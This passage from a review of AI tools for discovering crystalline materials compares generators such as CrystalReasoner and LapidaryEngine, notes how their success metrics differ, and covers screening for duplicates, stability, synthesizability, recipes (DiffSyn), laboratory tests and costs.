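*CrystalReasoner* (Wu, Falletta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that generates crystal structures from written instructions. The team started from a language model with about three billion weights and trained it to describe a crystal before writing its coordinates. The description gives the symmetry first, then each atom's neighbours and bond lengths, and finally properties such as the band gap. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for structures that were physically valid and had low energies.

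The researchers tested CrystalReasoner on 1,024 formulas absent from its training data, generating ten structures for each. About 97 percent of the structures had the requested composition, and 59 percent had at least the requested symmetry. Only 3.7 percent were stable, different from the other generated structures and absent from the training data, compared with 2.5 percent for the best earlier language-model method. Some of the formulas may have no stable structure, which would lower the rate for any model. The user also has to supply a formula, so CrystalReasoner can't handle a request that only describes a use for the material.

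In Toyota's *LapidaryEngine* (Ito, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a loose request into a detailed structural description in the style of Robocrystallographer. A diffusion model builds a crystal from the description, and the user can then ask for changes. In one example, the user asked for an element more readily available than strontium, and the system substituted calcium. *Lang2Str* (2026) similarly divides the work between a language model and a generator.

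The success rates for these systems look very different, mainly because the tests are different:

| Generator | Success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| CrysVCD | 85% | Within 100 meV per atom of the hull |
| LapidaryEngine | 77.2% | Negative predicted formation energy |
| CrystalReasoner | 30.5% | Within 100 meV per atom of the hull, unique, new to the model and with the requested symmetry |
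| CrystalReasoner | 3.7% | On or below the hull, unique and new to the model |
| Lang2Str | 3.2% | Stable, unique and new, checked with DFT |

LapidaryEngine's rate is high because its test is the weakest. Lang2Str's rate rises to 6 percent if the system discards poor candidates along the way. The 2025 review *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* warns that different thresholds and energy calculations often make such rates impossible to compare directly.

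### Removing duplicates

It makes sense to do the easiest checks first, whether a shortlist comes from a search or a generator. A program can compare the structures with one another and with the databases to remove repeats. A database match can also show that a material isn't new, but a known material may still be the best choice for the job, and there may already be a method for making it.

The check misses a lot because most generators produce only ordered crystals, and an ordered version of a known disordered material can look new. This happened with the compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that MatterGen's developers used as their laboratory example. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) cites a later analysis that identified it as part of a known disordered family. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann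 and colleagues, 2026) reports that chemists had made a disordered form of the compound, TaCr₂O₆, in 1971.

Database labels are also incomplete. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that the Materials Project lists YSnCu as theoretical, although an experimental database already includes it. A literature search is therefore worth doing before laboratory work begins.

### Calculating stability and the target property

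The next check, energy above hull, can rule out a compound that would release a lot of energy by breaking up into others. A neural network can estimate this energy first, with DFT used only for the candidates that look good. A vibration test like CrysVCD's can rule out arrangements that would collapse even though their energy is low.

A strict limit on energy will also reject real materials. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) found 21 forms of silica in the Materials Project within 10 meV per atom of the hull, but cristobalite, a common form, wasn't among them.

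Researchers then simulate the property they want. CLaC searches by resemblance, so this may be the first time anyone has calculated that property for a crystal it retrieved. The simulation can rule out an electrolyte whose lithium ions face a high energy barrier, or an insulator whose band gap is small. Fast estimates help here too, but they need checking. For CoSnO₂, a network predicted a dielectric constant (a measure of how strongly a material responds to an electric field) of 62.2, while DFT gave 70.5 along one direction of the crystal.

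Passing this check doesn't guarantee the same performance in a real sample, with its grain boundaries and impurities.

### Stable materials that nobody can make

Stability is different from ease of synthesis. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it persists because its atoms can't easily rearrange. Conversely, a compound may be the most stable option at absolute zero but still be hard to make, because in a hot furnace its elements may mix at random, or other compounds may form first and use up the ingredients.

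Di Gianluca and colleagues tested this at the University of Florida. They chose 34 three-element compounds that databases placed on or near the hull, melted the elements together with an electric arc, and identified the products by X-ray diffraction.

| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted stable structure formed | 6 |
| A different ordered structure formed | 2 |
| Elements mixed on shared sites | 11 |
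| Other compounds formed instead | 11 |
| The predicted structure didn't form and the product was unclear | 4 |

Only three of the six successes were new compounds, as far as the team could find. Some of the failures might have worked with a method other than arc melting. Many of the targets also combined elements that have no known three-element compound, or only one, and such combinations may be unusually difficult.

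Disorder was often predictable. A model that uses only a compound's formula put the chance of disorder above 50 percent for nine of the ten compounds that formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and at 20 percent or less for the three new compounds. But screening candidates with this model wouldn't have prevented most of the syntheses that produced other compounds, because many of their targets had low predicted disorder.

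Other groups' results have varied widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds within a single well-understood family, and another that tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. As with the elpasolites, success in one family doesn't show how well a method will work elsewhere.

The best-known test is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory. Its researchers first reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, but critics reanalysed the data and concluded that none were new. The corrected count is 36 of 57, made in 17 days according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). This count includes partly disordered versions of the targets, and "new" now means new to the laboratory's prediction system.

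Prein and colleagues tried to predict directly whether a compound can be made. They trained one network on compositions and another on structures, using a record of which Materials Project compositions had experimental entries. On test data, 76 percent of the compositions their combined model accepted had already been made, compared with 53 percent for a simple rule that accepted everything within 50 meV per atom of the hull. Both methods accepted about 80 percent of the compositions that chemists had made. The true accuracy may be higher, because some of the unmade compounds could be makeable.

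### Finding a recipe

A compound that can be made still needs the right ingredients, temperature and time. DiffSyn, which MIT publicised in February 2026, suggests these for zeolites, porous crystals used as catalysts and filters. Elsa Olivetti, one of the researchers behind CLaC, also worked on DiffSyn.

In *DiffSyn*, Pan, Kwon and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 23,961 recipes from 50 years of papers. A user enters the desired zeolite structure and an organic molecule to act as a template for its pores. DiffSyn starts from random numbers and refines them into a recipe that lists the proportions of ingredients such as silicon, aluminium, sodium and water, the temperature and the crystallisation time. It gives many recipes because a zeolite can often be made in several ways. It can produce 1,000 in under a minute, according to MIT DMSE's *How generative AI can help scientists synthesize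 complex materials*. Researchers can then rank them by ingredient cost and the time needed.

For the laboratory test, the team chose a zeolite structure called UFI and a template that no published UFI recipe had used. They made the zeolite four times. The crystals had 19 silicon atoms for every aluminium atom. This ratio is the highest recorded for UFI and should help the crystals withstand heat.

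The structure wasn't new, and the team added a small amount of existing UFI to start the crystals growing. DiffSyn doesn't handle such choices. It mostly suggested temperatures of 100 to 150 °C, but the researchers used 175 °C, a less common suggestion, because they knew a higher temperature would speed up the process and prevent an unwanted zeolite from forming. They didn't test whether recipes very different from DiffSyn's would fail, so it is unclear how much the suggestions contributed.

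A recipe model can rule out a candidate in practice if every route needs unavailable ingredients or extreme conditions, but it can't prove that no route exists. DiffSyn covers only zeolites, and its developers say that getting good data is now the main obstacle to extending the approach to other materials.

### Measurement and cost

Prein and colleagues took candidates all the way from databases to the laboratory:

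| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Simulated structures in three databases | 4.4 million |
| Predicted to be possible to make | 1.3 million |
| Top scores, without platinum-group metals | About 15,000 |
| Non-toxic oxides | About 500 |
| Probably not made before, with realistic chemistry | 80 |
| Attempted in the laboratory | 24 |
| Sample could be examined | 16 |
| Target structure formed | 7 |

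Eight samples were lost because they stuck to their crucibles, which no calculation on the crystal would have predicted. The researchers counted only one of the seven successes as completely new. It was a form of Y₂MnFeO₆ that made up only 3.3 percent of its sample, too little to be useful without a better recipe.

X-ray diffraction can rule out a sample that has the wrong structure. It doesn't show whether the material has the desired property, so researchers must also measure that. For an electrolyte, they measure its conductivity and then test it in a battery.

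Cost can rule out a material that has passed every other test. The three new compounds from Florida (GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si) are mostly platinum, so Prein and colleagues' filter would have removed them near the start. Researchers can check the price of the elements immediately, but other costs emerge only later. Nordqvist points out that a manufacturer must also be able to produce the material consistently and combine it with other components.

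### What a better first list would save

CLaC belongs at the start of this process. Prein and colleagues looked for compounds they could make, without a particular use in mind. A language search could first narrow the same millions of structures to those that might suit a battery or a solar cell, and later checks could then remove the unstable and impractical ones.

This could save experts a lot of reading and computing. Mouyang Cheng, one of CrysVCD's developers, told Winn that checking generated materials, especially their stability, accounts for about 90 percent of the computing and can take weeks or months. A shorter list would reduce that work. In the elpasolite study, under ideal conditions, GPT-5.4 found nearly all the targets after checking 5,000 formulas instead of two million. Neither example measures experts' time, however, and Nordqvist cautions against treating CLaC's database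 results as a measured cut in development costs.

The counterargument is that choosing candidates was never the slowest step. Synthesis now often takes the most time between an idea and a usable material, according to the MIT article on DiffSyn. Each batch of UFI needed a day of mixing and seven days of heating. Testing can take even longer. Researchers ran 1,000 charge-discharge cycles on the electrolyte LAGCO, which would take about 12 weeks at two hours per cycle.

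How much CLaC could help depends on whether it improves the list of candidates or only produces it faster. Suppose choosing candidates takes two weeks, making and testing each one takes another two, and one in 20 works. Finding a good material then takes about 42 weeks if the laboratory tests one at a time. An instant search would save two weeks, while doubling the success rate to one in ten would save 20.

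Laboratories can also save time by testing samples in parallel. Prein and colleagues heated 12 samples at a time and finished all their experiments in three days. Parallel testing works well for simple oxide powders, but less well for materials that need individual recipes or months of battery tests, where each bad candidate wastes much more time.
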